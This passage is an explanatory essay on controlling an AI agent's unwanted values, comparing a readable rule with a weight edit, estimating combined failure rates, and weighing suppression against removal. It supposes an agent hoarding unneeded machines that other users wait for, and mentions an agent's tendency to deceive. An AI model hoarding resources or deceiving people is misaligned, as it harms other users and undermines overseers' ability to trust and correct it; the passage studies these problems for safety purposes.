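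Developers can easily read and check a rule, and if a round of training weakens it, they can restore it the same day. They can't read a change to the weights in this way. Combining a rule with an edit that weakens the value would be safer than relying on either alone. How much safer depends on whether the two fail on the same jobs. Suppose the weakened value still prompts hoarding in 1% of a million jobs, and the rule also fails in 1% of jobs. If the failures are independent, about 100 jobs end with a needless machine. If tight deadlines cause both failures, the number could be as high as 10,000.

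For hoarding, dependable suppression is probably enough. Holding an unneeded machine does limited harm, the scheduling software can detect most cases, and other users benefit equally whether the machine is released by rule or willingly. Suppression would work less well for a tendency to deceive, since no software can recognise every misleading statement and a single failure could be serious. The developers would have much more reason to insist on removing that tendency.

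Suppression may also fail to give the agent what it asked for. A rule that frees the machines is enough if the agent wanted the change because other people were waiting for them. But if the agent wanted to stop caring about spare machines, it will still want them while obeying a rule against them.
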